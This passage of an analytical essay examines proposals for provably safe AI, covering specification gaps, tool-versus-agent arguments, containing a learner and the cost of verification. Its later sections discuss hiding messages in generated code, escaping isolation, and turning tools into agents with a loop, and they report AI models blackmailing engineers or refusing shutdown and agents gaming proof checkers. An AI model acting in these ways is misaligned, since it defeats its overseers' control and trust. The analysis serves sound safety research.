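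In both the lean-zip case and Cryspen's own account, the verified part works correctly and the bugs are just outside it. This is good evidence that proofs work for what they cover. It is also why Cryspen considers manual review and testing as essential for verified libraries as for any others.

### An author who looks for gaps

Most omissions from a specification do no damage when the programmer is honest. Someone writing a sorting function has no wish to make its running time reveal a secret, so it hardly matters that the specification allows it. But an untrusted author may do anything the specification doesn't forbid. Suppose that one in every 100,000 programs that meet a specification is dangerous. An author choosing at random will rarely pick a dangerous one, but a hostile author who can recognize them will pick one every time.

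The main attraction of proof-carrying code is that the user needn't trust its author, but the user still depends on the author's good intentions for anything the policy omits. Tegmark and Omohundro allow for a hostile author, so their specifications must have far fewer gaps than specifications for code written by a trusted team.

People can close some gaps all at once by forbidding every action except those they list. For example, a program on a computer without a network connection can't send data over the network, even if its specification doesn't forbid it. A specification can also allow only one correct output for each input, as the one for sorting does, so the program's author can't choose the results. But many useful tasks have several acceptable answers, and a list of permitted actions doesn't cover side effects its writers don't know about, such as the traces a program leaves in a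 processor's cache.

### Checking the specification

Human review is the obvious safeguard, and the amount to read seems manageable. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, one person would need 130 hours to read the 26,000 lines that people have to trust in DeepMind's Signal project.

Formal specifications can be hard to understand. *The Illusion of Understanding* (Foy, 2023) describes an experiment at MIT Lincoln Laboratory in which people saw the formal specification of an AI agent's plan for a virtual game and had to judge whether the plan would succeed. They were right less than half the time. A cryptographer who spends weeks on a familiar standard should do much better, but she also has to notice missing conditions, which is harder than spotting an error in a line that is there.

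AI critics can read far more than people can. But the one that Bursuc and colleagues used on their translations missed some problems, even though it could compare each translation with an original. A critic reviewing a new specification has no original to compare it with. It may also overlook the same things as the model that wrote the specification.

Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the DeepMind researchers, doesn't want AI to generate both the goals and the proofs. He compares this to taking an exam you wrote yourself, according to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*. In his team's project, AI models helped write the specifications and people reviewed them.

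Another check is to have several authors write the specification separately and then try to prove that the versions are equivalent. If they aren't, at least one is wrong. If three authors each have an independent 10% chance of forgetting a condition, the chance that all three forget it is one in a thousand. But people with the same training tend to forget the same things, so all three specifications could omit running time and still be equivalent.

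Developers can also state the overall goal briefly, for example that nobody can forge a signature without the key, and prove that the detailed specification achieves it. The short statement is easier to review, though it can have gaps too.

Finally, people can test a specification by checking that good programs satisfy it and bad ones don't. The program that always returns an empty list would have immediately revealed the flaw in the duplicate-removal specification. DeepMind's agents went further with two old Signal bugs and proved that the altered versions were insecure. A team can do this for every bug on record, but it can test for a new kind of bug only if somebody thinks of it.

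### Does the image contain a pedestrian?

These checks can improve a specification, but someone has to write it first. For many tasks that neural networks do well, such as deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, nobody knows how to write one.

A specification can't list the right answer for every image, because even at 32 by 32 pixels there are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, possible black-and-white images. A rule for recognising people from pixels would have to cover people who are wearing raincoats, half hidden by parked cars or pushing bicycles. Nobody has managed to write such a rule, so engineers train networks on labelled examples instead.

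The specification could require the program to answer "yes" exactly when most people would, but a proof would need a mathematical description of what most people would answer. A second neural network could provide that description. The proof would then show only that the program agrees with that network, even where the network is wrong about what people would answer.

The specification could instead refer to the street, requiring a "yes" exactly when a pedestrian is in front of the camera. No program can meet this specification, because a life-size photograph of a pedestrian on the back of a van can produce the same image as a real pedestrian. Given the same input, the program gives the same answer, which is wrong in one of the two cases. A weaker specification could allow a small error rate, but proving that a program meets it would require a model of what cameras encounter on real streets.

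A set of labelled photographs gives a formal specification, such as that the program must label 10,000 particular images correctly. But a program could meet this specification by storing those images with their labels and answering "no" to every other image, and it would be lethal in a car.

Testing on 10,000 new photographs is more informative. If the program gets all of them right, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.03% on photographs from the same source. This is good statistical evidence but not a proof, and it is of little use for predicting the program's errors in a snowstorm if none of the photographs shows snow.

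Engineers could prove that a pedestrian detector never crashes, answers within 20 milliseconds and never opens a network connection. If AI extracted the detector from a neural network and rewrote it as ordinary code, such proofs would make it safer software, but they wouldn't show that it detects pedestrians.

Sometimes a designer can write a specification that doesn't depend on identifying pedestrians. For example, a car that must not hit anything solid needs reliable distance measurements instead, but it will also brake for a cardboard box.

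### Defining harm

Goals such as "does no harm" are even harder to specify. If harm means leaving someone worse off than they would have been had the program done nothing, a program that does nothing always passes. If harm means leaving someone worse off than the best available action for them would have, almost any decision between people with conflicting interests counts as harm. A navigation program that sends traffic down one of two quiet streets would violate this specification whichever street it chose.

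A definition limited to serious and foreseeable harm is closer to the standards that courts and hospitals use. But "serious" and "foreseeable" would also need formal definitions, and the proof would need a model of what each action will do to everyone it affects.

### Specifications that are easy to write

Tegmark and Omohundro would start with easier properties than these, such as that nobody gets into a computer without valid credentials. A first attempt at that one might be:

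access(*a*, *t*) implies that for some credential *c* and some time *s* ≤ *t*, shown(*c*, *s*) and valid(*c*, *a*, *t*)

In words, if anyone has access to account *a* at time *t*, someone has already shown a credential that is valid for that account at time *t*. This lets a stranger in as soon as the owner has logged in, because it doesn't require the person with access to be the one who showed the credential. Adding the connection *u* to both sides fixes this, so that access(*u*, *a*, *t*) requires shown(*u*, *c*, *s*). A thief with a stolen password still gets in, but the repaired property would be well worth having, and it is short enough for many people to examine.

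The easiest specifications apply to almost any program. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* describes a proof about Binder, a Linux driver that programs use to communicate. The proof shows that the part of Binder that decodes bytes from other programs returns either a valid object or an error, and never crashes, whatever the bytes are. It relies on one unproved axiom, about how much memory a value takes up.

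Anthropic and Theorem used a similar property for their 123 libraries. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, Claude turned existing automated tests into specifications and proved that 239 entry points to the libraries would not crash under stated conditions. The project also found hundreds of hidden bugs. Triggering one bug in an image decoder took almost 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, so ordinary tests would probably miss it. Anthropic stresses that each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions stated in its proof.

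A specification can also come from a published standard. Apple proved that its implementations of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, a signature method, conform to FIPS 203 and FIPS 204. Experts outside the company can study these standards too, so there is a good chance that someone will find any mistakes in them.

*After Cheap Discovery* notes that adopting a specification that rules out a category of bug is a single decision, after which nobody has to find those bugs or argue about which to fix first.

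The proposal is valuable even if it works only where specifications are easy to write. Those areas include a lot of important software, such as cryptography, access control and the code that reads files and messages. They also include mathematics and many search problems, where anyone can check an answer.

Much of what people would want to extract from neural networks has no complete specification. People usually train a network because they have examples of a task but no rule for it, and without a rule they can't specify it completely. For those tasks, the proposal can deliver readable software with proved limits on what it can access, but people would still have to test how well it does its job.

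### What practitioners doubt

An engineer at the software consultancy Tweag (2026) tried the division of labour that Tegmark and Omohundro recommend, writing only specifications and letting a language model generate all the code. He found AI's ability to write proofs very promising, but he wasn't convinced that writing tight specifications is a good or efficient way to program. He notes that this was one small experiment.

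Will Wilson, who runs the testing company Antithesis, points out that a proof doesn't protect against hardware failures or users' mistakes. Inc. Russia reports that his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, then found more defects in the verified code with its own tests. Wilson sells an alternative to proof, but his experience agrees with what Fonseca and colleagues found. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, accepts that verification won't solve every problem but considers it an important line of defence against attacks. In the New York Times, Metz adds that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application.

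June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proof and now run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that developers who use AI to automate specifications may get a false sense of security. When a program passes the check, developers see the same message whether the specification is weak or good. Andronick and Klein sell human expertise, so they have some financial interest in this view, but the duplicate-removal specification shows that the danger is real. The danger would be greater under the proposal, where the AI that helps people find omissions may be one that nobody trusts.

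## Whether verified software stays a tool, and the risk from the AI that writes it

Even with a good specification and a valid proof, the proposal could fail to keep AI under control in two ways. Someone could use verified programs to build an agent, a system that chooses and takes its own actions to pursue a goal. Or the learner could do harm in the laboratory before deployment.

### The case for tools

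The argument about tools and agents is older than today's language models. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the institute, which hoped to build a superintelligent agent with carefully designed goals, and asked why the system had to be an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but only scores the possible routes and displays the best one. If he doesn't like that route, he can ask for another.

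Karnofsky described an agent as a program with two steps, given some data *D* and a quantity *P* to maximize:

1. Calculate which action would lead to the highest *P*, based on *D*.
2. Carry out that action.

A tool also calculates an action first, but then it shows people the action, its likely consequences and the alternatives. Karnofsky thought that in most modern software, calculating and acting are separate steps, so programmers can keep the calculation and leave out the code that acts.

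In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of his essay, Karnofsky answered several objections. One was that a powerful AI would have to improve itself and would become an agent in the process. He replied that people could run the improvement for a set number of rounds and get a new tool at the end. If the tool needed more data, it could describe what to collect, and people would decide whether to collect it. He accepted that somebody might build an agent to get ahead of rivals, but thought the remedy was security measures against such people.

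Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that the first step is already dangerous. A general planner needs a model of the world, an understanding of what the user wants, a way to search an enormous number of plans and a way to explain its choice. The explanation alone is a serious problem, because a chess computer's full reason for moving a pawn may be a tree of billions of positions. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can confirm this by reading the sequence. If the AI's score depends on how things turn out, a false explanation that gets people to carry out the plan may score better than a true one. Yudkowsky did not completely deny that tools are safer, but he thought the word "tool" made a hard design problem sound easy.

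One reader of the repost imagined a tool that works out how to achieve peace on earth and then asks the user to press Enter. In this scenario, no people are left two years later.

Verified software solves part of this problem. People don't need to follow the reasoning behind an answer if a proof checker can confirm that the answer meets their specification. This works for a forced checkmate because the rules of chess are complete, but not for the cancer drug, because nobody can write the specification.

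Verified software also repairs a weak point in Karnofsky's argument. He assumed that a programmer writes the two steps separately, but nobody writes the steps of a neural network. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen says that the danger of agent-like planning inside a tool seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw GPT-3, which could imitate agents well even though OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. The proposal would return to ordinary code, the kind of software Karnofsky had in mind. Engineers can search such code for every instruction that sends a command to another machine, and can prove that the program never sends one.

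### Why people turn tools into agents

Branwen's first argument is economic. Suppose a program needs 10 seconds to reach a decision and a person needs another 10 to approve it. Removing the person doubles the speed. If a better program needs only a tenth of a second, removing the person makes the process 101 times faster. The pressure to remove people therefore grows as AI improves.

People may also stop improving on what the software does alone. In "advanced chess", human players work with chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including trivial ones such as clicking on the wrong square. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's essay described a similar progression in his job. He writes a program that answers a question, and once it does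 so reliably, he lets it act with as little human input as possible.

Branwen's second argument is that agents also learn better. An agent can always limit itself to answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. Often it will be better, because it can choose what to look at next. Suppose a machine starts working above an unknown setting that could lie in any of 1,024 places. A system that must choose all its tests in advance needs 1,023, but one that chooses each test after seeing the last result needs only 10, because it can halve the remaining possibilities each time.

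This second argument applies more to the learner than to the finished software. A sorting program gains nothing from running its own experiments, but a network meant to discover new drugs may gain a great deal. A company that followed the proposal would therefore have a strong reason to make its learner an agent, even if everything it sold was a tool.

### Services instead of one agent

Competition need not push people out of every decision, though. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects people to let machines make many tactical decisions, such as those in missile defence and financial trading, because speed is critical. Strategic decisions are less urgent, and a system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from.

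Drexler describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, including the service of developing new ones. Translation is his main example. A translator may need to know a lot about history and physics, but its job is only to turn one text into another. Developers build such a system, test it and release a stable version, so the product doesn't need to contain the machinery that created it.

He also answers the worry about manipulative advice. Let *V* be the value of a plan if the client carries it out, and *q* the probability that she does. If developers train a system to get results, and nothing happens when she rejects the plan, the system will maximize *qV*, so being persuasive raises its score. If they train it to maximize *V* on the assumption that she accepts, *q* drops out and being persuasive no longer raises its score.

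For example, suppose an honest plan is worth 100 and has a 50% chance of acceptance, while a flattering one is worth 80 and has a 90% chance. The first system chooses the flattering plan because its expected value is 72, compared with 50 for the honest plan. The second chooses the honest one. Drexler warns that competition may favour the first kind of system anyway, since customers buy advice that appeals to them.

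Drexler separates development from use, much as Tegmark and Omohundro propose, but he doesn't require anyone to understand or verify the services. He concedes there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Someone could use the services to build a dangerous agent, and he thinks this is likely unless people actively prevent it. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he writes that his general picture still fits reality quite well, though language models developed very differently from anything he had anticipated.

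### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI", proposed in 2025, is a tool that remains a neural network. According to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*, it would only observe the world and answer questions, and it would show people its reasoning. It is meant to give honest answers that people can verify, even when they don't like them. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to build it, with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million.

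Bengio also wants to use Scientist AI as a check on agents. For example, Scientist AI could estimate the probability that an agent's planned action would cause harm, and a simple program could block the action if the estimate was too high. This resembles the gatekeeper that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, but it relies on an estimate instead of a proof.

An advantage of Scientist AI is that nobody has to define harm or pedestrians in a formal language. But without a proof, occasional errors can add up. If it has a one in a thousand chance of missing each harmful action, independently each time, an agent that tries a thousand harmful actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Somebody could also turn a general question-answering system like this into an agent.

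### A loop around a tool

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds calls tool AI "basically an unstable proposal". As soon as a company releases a tool, he expects somebody to ask it which action would be best and to have it express the answer as commands for a robot. A short script can do the rest:

1. Send the tool a goal and a record of everything that has happened so far, and ask for the next commands.
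2. Pass the commands to the robot.
3. Add the results to the record and start again.

He concludes that "a trivial for-loop is the only difference between a tool and an agent". (A for-loop is the programming instruction for repeating something.)

This is true of a tool that accepts any goal in any situation and returns a plan. Proving that the tool never connects to a network wouldn't help, and neither would removing its memory, because the script has the connection and keeps the record.

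But the script doesn't decide what to do. It only repeats the question and carries out the answer, so the resulting agent is no more general than the program inside the loop:

| Verified program | What a loop around it can do |
|---|---|
| Sorts a list | Sort the same list again |
| Chooses a chess move | Play chess |
| Estimates how poisonous a molecule is | Search for poisons |
| Returns a plan for any goal | Act as a general agent |

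The objection therefore fails for sorting and does no harm in chess. The program that estimates toxicity is a harder case because, although it has one narrow function and only answers questions, it could be misused. Its makers may want it for rejecting unsafe drugs, but a script could propose thousands of molecules and use the program to select the most toxic.

A script can turn a program that predicts the results of actions into a planner by running it on many possible actions and comparing the predictions. With 10 possible actions at each of 5 steps, the script has only 100,000 plans to compare. With 20 steps it has 10²⁰, far too many to try one by one, so it would also need a good way to guess which plans are promising. A predictor is therefore most dangerous where short plans can do serious harm.

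### What the proposal would have to forbid

If deployed software is to remain a set of tools, people have to refuse some specifications even when AI could write a program and prove that it meets them. The clearest case is a specification for a program that accepts any goal and returns a plan of action. A program that predicts how people and machines will respond to any action is nearly as risky. A narrow predictor also needs restrictions if its worst possible use is catastrophic.

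Restricting a program's input helps keep it a tool. A chess program that accepts only board positions can't plan for a robot, because nobody can describe the robot's situation to it. Someone could describe that situation to a program that accepts any text.

A proof checker can enforce these restrictions once they are in the specification, but it can't stop a company from writing a specification without them. The company may have good reasons to want a general planner. Tegmark hopes that tool AI can help cure cancer, and much of medical research consists of deciding which experiment to do next. If people made those decisions and verified programs only analysed the results, the people would be the slow part of the work, and Branwen's economic argument would apply. The company might then have a neural network make the decisions and use the verified programs as tools, but the network itself would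 be unverified.

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed a better defence, in which robots, drones and laboratory machines have secure hardware that checks for a proof that an action is safe before allowing it. Hatfield-Dodds's script would then fail at the second step, because the robot would reject commands without such a proof. This defence requires the hardware in nearly every machine that could do serious harm, and a specification of which actions are safe in the physical world. Tegmark's 2025 talk leaves out the hardware, so the only obstacle to the loop is that each tool is narrow.

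Even a narrow tool that nobody puts in a loop can have bad effects through its users. Branwen's example is drivers who make traffic worse by following directions from apps, an effect known as Braess's paradox.

Suppose 4,000 drivers can choose between two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes *n*/100 minutes when *n* cars use it. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. If the drivers split evenly, everyone needs 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then a shortcut that takes no time opens between the two narrow roads. A narrow road takes at most 40 minutes, so taking both is always fastest for each driver. When everyone does so, the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A navigation program could come with a valid proof that it gives every driver the fastest available route, and everyone who used it would arrive 15 minutes later than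 before the shortcut opened.

### The learner still has to run

These restrictions apply to deployed software, but the learner can't be narrow, because the proposal calls for the most powerful networks available. Tegmark and Omohundro write that an AGI's computations are dangerous only when they lead to harmful actions in the world. The public can't use an unreleased learner for harm, but the learner can still act while developers train it, test it or have it write code.

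An AI that writes verified code already takes many actions to do so. In one of Sun and colleagues' runs, an agent tried to fetch something from outside its environment and failed only because the environment was sealed.

Someone can also steal a learner and deploy it, whatever its developer had decided. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a powerful language model whose parameters leaked within a week, although Meta had shared it only with academic researchers. In another case, an anonymous hacker altered an openly available model and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. Tegmark and Omohundro also expect AGIs to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail people, and the staff working on a learner would be obvious targets.

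### The timing problem

Tegmark and Omohundro concede that their method may arrive too late. As networks grow more capable, they may become dangerous just to run before they can turn most of their useful knowledge into verified code. If networks can do this before they become dangerous, developers can stop at that point, export the knowledge and never build anything more dangerous.

They worry that *E* may be at least at the level of AGI, since humans are the only species that can explain much of their know-how, and that by then it may be too late.

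Tegmark later conjectured that the extractable share of a network's knowledge grows with its intelligence. If this is right, the problem is worse, because people would extract the most from networks close to superintelligence, which are also the most dangerous to run.

*E* and *D* vary from task to task. Language models can already write many small programs with proofs, so for those tasks *E* is in the past. But nobody has turned a large model's ability to translate or to find new proofs into a verified program, or knows how capable a model would have to be to do this. *D* also depends on the kind of harm. A network might be able to break into computers, and so be dangerous to run, long before it could design a weapon.

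### Misbehaviour before deployment

Bengio founded LawZero partly because he sees signs of deception and self-preservation in today's leading models. The Decoder gives two of his examples. Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus blackmailed engineers in a test to prevent its shutdown, and OpenAI's o3 refused to shut down despite explicit requests. Bengio expects such behaviour to increase as models become more capable and independent.

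Neither example involves harm to anyone outside a laboratory. They are evidence that a network may work against its operators, but not that its operators can't contain it.

Testing can also be dangerous. If a developer tests how well its agents can hack and the test isn't fully isolated, the agents could break into a real company's systems even though nobody has deployed them.

A hacking test encourages agents to break into things, of course, which a request for a better compression algorithm does not.

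Even when a request is harmless, the learner can have an incentive to cheat if its work counts only when the proof checker accepts it. Agents in several verification projects have already tried to pass the checks without doing the work.

Drexler is less worried about this stage. He argues that basic AI research needs little human intervention because its products need not affect the world directly, but this is true only while those products stay isolated. He also argues that AI systems would collude to deceive people only under peculiar and fragile conditions. But he has in mind diverse systems with separate tasks, and many copies of one learner working on the same task would be a much weaker check on one another.

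### Containing the learner

The most direct response is to isolate the learner properly, on computers with no outside connection. McCluskey suggested proving that the learner is isolated, but the proof would have to cover every way out, including indirect ones such as traces in a processor's cache, and it can't cover an employee who copies the parameters.

Isolation also requires that the learner can work without the outside world. This is possible in mathematics, because a proof checker provides all the feedback the learner needs. In drug research, somebody has to take the learner's questions to a laboratory and bring back the results. If each exchange takes a day, a series of 1,000 experiments takes almost three years. A competitor that connects its learner directly to laboratory robots could finish much sooner.

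Drexler lists further limits that developers can impose without understanding what happens inside a network. They can restrict the information it receives, train it for one speciality, and reset it to a saved state between jobs so that it remembers nothing from earlier ones. These limits reduce its ability to plan over long periods, but they probably also make it a worse learner.

A second reply is to let nothing out except code that has passed a proof checker. People write the checker, so they can use one they trust. The learner then can't get a program released by arguing for it.

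Guarding against the AI that writes the software requires a checker that withstands an author looking for its bugs, and a specification that rules out harmful behaviour. The AI could also hide messages in the code. If there are 1,000 places where it can choose between two equivalent ways of writing something, its choices can encode 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of text. A message has an effect only if someone or something reads it, but a later version of the AI might do so if its training data includes the program. Converting every program to a standard form before release would remove most of these choices. The proof has even more room for messages, so it would be safest to check it inside the AI's contained environment and then delete it.

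Tegmark and Omohundro also want AGI to help people find gaps in their specifications, which makes this rule harder to keep. This help would be advice in ordinary language, which a proof checker cannot check, and it would go to the people who decide which programs may leave. If the learner gives the advice, code is no longer the only thing that gets out. To keep the rule, the advice would have to come from a weaker AI that people have better reason to trust.

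The third reply is to have weaker systems do the extraction. As an alternative to having the learner explain itself, Tegmark and Omohundro propose a second AI that reads the learner's parameters. In the safest version, developers would train the learner only on recorded data, with no tools and nothing to act on, then save its parameters as a file and never run it again. The second AI would study the file, and the learner would have had almost no opportunity to act.

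For this to work, a weaker system must be able to understand a stronger one. There is little evidence so far that it can, since the automatic methods work on tiny networks and Goworek and colleagues got exact copies only of networks that a model had written. Recorded data must also be enough to teach the skill. If Branwen is right, learners that can act will often do better, so developers would have to accept a less capable learner to get one that never acts.

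They could go further and use only models that are already in wide use, as many of the verification projects of 2026 did. Having such a model write verified software adds little to the risks it already poses, so the timing problem hardly arises. But those projects don't depend on any decision about what to do with more powerful networks, which the proposal was originally meant to control.

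## Performance, cost and who would require it

Even if developers can run the learner safely, they still have to persuade customers to accept verified software in place of a neural network. Tegmark and Omohundro write that if verified programs come to replicate what powerful networks do, "we shouldn't expect to suffer a performance hit". In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds calls the idea of doing without generally capable AI "uncompetitive", because he doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best.

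These claims conflict less than they seem to. Tegmark and Omohundro mean that once somebody has found a good algorithm, ordinary code can run it as well as a network can. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anybody will find one for the tasks where networks are furthest ahead. He is glad to use software wherever it does better, but he expects that some tasks will still need networks, and the disagreement is over how many.

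Where a good algorithm exists, a program that implements it usually needs far less computation than a neural network. A language model that uses all of its 100 billion parameters at every step needs about 200 billion arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word it writes, while a processor can add two ten-digit numbers with a single instruction. The proof doesn't slow the program down, because the computer can check it once and store the result.

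### Where programs win and where networks do

The first three rows of this table come from the extraction experiments by Gross, Goworek and their colleagues. The fourth comes from ImageNet, a contest in recognizing objects in photographs, where a program was counted as right if the correct label was among its five guesses.

| Task | Explicit method | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Find the largest of four small numbers | Always right | Wrong on about 13,000 of 16.8 million inputs |
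| Play Breakout, with a network that a language model wrote | Same move as the network in all 49,189 positions | |
| Recognize handwritten digits | 82% right, by comparison with average images | 96.7% right |
| Recognize objects in photographs (2012) | 26.2% wrong, with features designed by people | 15.3% wrong |
| Hold an open conversation | Nothing comparable | Routine |

The ImageNet result is old, but it convinced most computer vision researchers to switch to neural networks, and they haven't switched back.

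Chess falls in between. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, searches through possible moves with ordinary code. Since 2020 it has used a small neural network to judge the positions it reaches, and in 2023 its developers deleted the older, hand-written code for judging them. Although chess has complete rules and centuries of written theory, people couldn't write a method for judging positions that worked as well as the one a network learned.

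The digit example is less discouraging than it looks, because a program of a few lines can match the network's accuracy of about 97%. The program stores all 60,000 training images and gives each new image the label of the closest stored one. Anyone can read the code, but its accuracy comes from the 47 megabytes of stored images. One could prove that the program always finds the closest image, but not that this image shows the same digit as the new one.

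### How much a program would have to hold

Large networks hold much more than 47 megabytes. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured the capacity of small language models by training them on random strings. A random string has no pattern to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorizing it, and the improvement shows how many bits the model has stored. With more strings, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

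At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters could hold 360 billion bits, or 45 gigabytes. That much code, at 40 characters per line, would be more than a billion lines.

The figure is only a rough guide. The largest model in Morris and colleagues' table of capacities has 6.9 million parameters, so applying their rate to 100 billion parameters extrapolates by a factor of about 15,000. Other experiments found lower rates. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, which would make 25 gigabytes. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits in a different set-up, which would make 10 gigabytes.

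All of these figures also estimate how much a network can hold, which can be more than a task needs. A program that translates French doesn't need to store the opening date of every bridge in France. But it must contain whatever part of the network's knowledge translation does require, and no rewriting can make that part smaller than its information content.

How far a model's knowledge can be compressed depends on the kind of knowledge. If a university could plausibly have opened in any of 500 years, storing the right year takes about 9 bits, and reasoning can't replace them. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested whether newer models store more facts for their size, using 1,400 questions about facts that can't be deduced from other facts. Among 100 models with known release dates, scores at a given size rose by only 0.0013 a month, which is statistically indistinguishable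 from zero. Li would have expected 0.0129 if facts compressed as fast as other abilities.

Other abilities do seem to fit into smaller models. Li notes that, on common benchmarks, a 2026 model with 7 billion parameters can match a 2023 model with 70 billion. This gives some support to Tegmark's prediction that most of a large model consists of facts, which developers could move into a database. A 45-gigabyte database would fit on a phone.

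But the 7-billion-parameter model is still a neural network. Li's results show that facts don't shrink, but they don't show that everything else can become readable code. Much of what a network has learned, such as what a face looks like or when a joke will offend, is neither a fact one could look up nor a short rule. If most of the remaining parameters encode this kind of knowledge, removing the facts will leave a smaller network that is just as hard to verify. Li's paper is also a single-author preprint.

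### A limit on trusted systems

A theorem from 2025 seems to limit verified AI however well people build it. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the following properties:

- Accuracy: it never gives a wrong answer, though it may reply "don't know".
- Trust: some group of people assume that it is accurate.
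- Human-level reasoning: it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a verifier classifies programs as harmless or harmful, and always finishes. Somebody writes a program, D, that runs the verifier on D itself. If the verifier classifies D as harmless, D does something harmful. Otherwise, D stops.

An accurate verifier can't return "harmless" for D, because D would then do harm. D therefore always stops and is harmless. Anyone who assumes the verifier is accurate can prove this, but the verifier can only return "don't know".

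Panigrahy and Sharan's main proof is about whether a program always finishes, and they extend it to harmful behaviour and many other properties. Building a better verifier that can handle D doesn't help, because somebody can write a new version of D that calls the better verifier. The limited running time of real computers doesn't help either. For any time limit, there is a question that takes the verifier almost the whole limit to answer, but that a person who trusts the verifier can answer with a short proof. They also prove a similar result for systems that give probabilities instead of definite answers.

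I think this matters very little for Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal. Nobody needs a program like D, and Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. A program that calculates taxes, for example, never has to answer questions about itself. The theorem also applies to neural networks, which can satisfy the definition of human-level reasoning only by making mistakes or lacking people's trust, so it is no reason to prefer them to verified software.

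In the most ambitious version of the 2023 proposal, people deploy an entire AGI made of proof-carrying code. If that AGI never made a false claim and people relied on this, its users could answer a few odd questions that it could not. Most users would probably accept this limit.

### What customers pay for

Investors expect someone to pay for proofs. Axiom, which has about 20 employees, raised $200 million in March 2026 at a $1.6 billion valuation, according to The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026). Its rival Harmonic is valued at $1.45 billion. Inc. Russia reports that a newer company, &Truth, has raised $70 million.

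All three sell verification as an addition to neural networks, not a replacement. Axiom's investors want it to improve the code that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code produce. One of them, Matt Kraning of Menlo Ventures, argues in SiliconANGLE (2026) that every business shipping AI-generated code is accepting an unknown risk, and that Axiom removes it. This is an investor's claim, and Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, points out that one can't always specify what it means for code to be correct. Under this business model, Axiom has more code to check as neural networks write more of it.

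Axiom's longer-term plan also keeps neural networks in use. The company recently had AI agents translate a 7,654-page reference work on algebra and geometry into about 16 million lines of Lean. In *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Mehta says the company wants to build a verified foundation that AI agents can rely on when they write software and, eventually, do science.

&Truth wants to verify software that already exists. Harmonic charges by use for Aristotle, which can now check programs in C and chip designs in Verilog, and chip makers including Nvidia are testing it. One of Harmonic's examples looks more like the proposal because AI wrote the software, although the method came from a research paper, not from inside a neural network. The American fusion laboratory DIII-D says that it gave Aristotle just that paper and a 254-word prompt, and four hours later had a new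 version of part of its reactor control software, according to Soni, in *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*.

Pramaana Labs, which raised $27 million in June 2026, sells something closer to Dalrymple and colleagues' gatekeeper. According to SiliconANGLE's *Pramaana Labs raises $27M to make AI prove its answers* (2026), a language model answers a question about tax, for example, and the product withholds the answer unless it can prove the answer correct under the rules. Customers still get the network's fluent answers, except those the product can't prove. The company is also aiming at medical diagnosis, where a complete set of rules will be much harder to find.

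Most early buyers are people for whom one bug can be very expensive. *Logical Intelligence*, a page by Pebblebed, which invests in the company of that name, says the company's first commercial success has been in cryptocurrency, where billions of dollars may depend on the code. VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship* reports that Theorem's customers include AI research labs, and that one company that already had a detailed 1,500-page specification turned it into 16,000 lines of trusted code.

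Large technology companies are more cautious because of the cost and time involved, according to Inc. Russia. Some of the work comes long after the first proof. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes code that Ochem had proved correct seven years earlier. The code hadn't changed, but the proof failed in the latest version of the tool, and he estimated that repairing it would take several days. He kept putting it off and eventually gave the job to an AI agent. Ochem is the product chief of AdaCore, which sells such tools, so he has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

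### Hardware that refuses unproven code

If customers won't choose verified software over neural networks, governments could require it. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this with drug approval. A company has to convince experts at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe before selling it, and the developer of a potentially harmful AI would likewise have to prove that it meets safety standards. Tegmark and Omohundro expect this requirement to make AI companies invest heavily in safety, as drug companies invest in clinical trials.

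Requiring a mathematical proof of safety would be much stricter than what the FDA does, so the comparison is misleading. Drug companies "prove" safety with statistics from trials, never with a mathematical proof, and the FDA approves many drugs with serious side effects because the benefits are greater. A regulator that copied the FDA would probably approve a neural network that had done well enough in tests, which is what Tegmark and Omohundro want to avoid.

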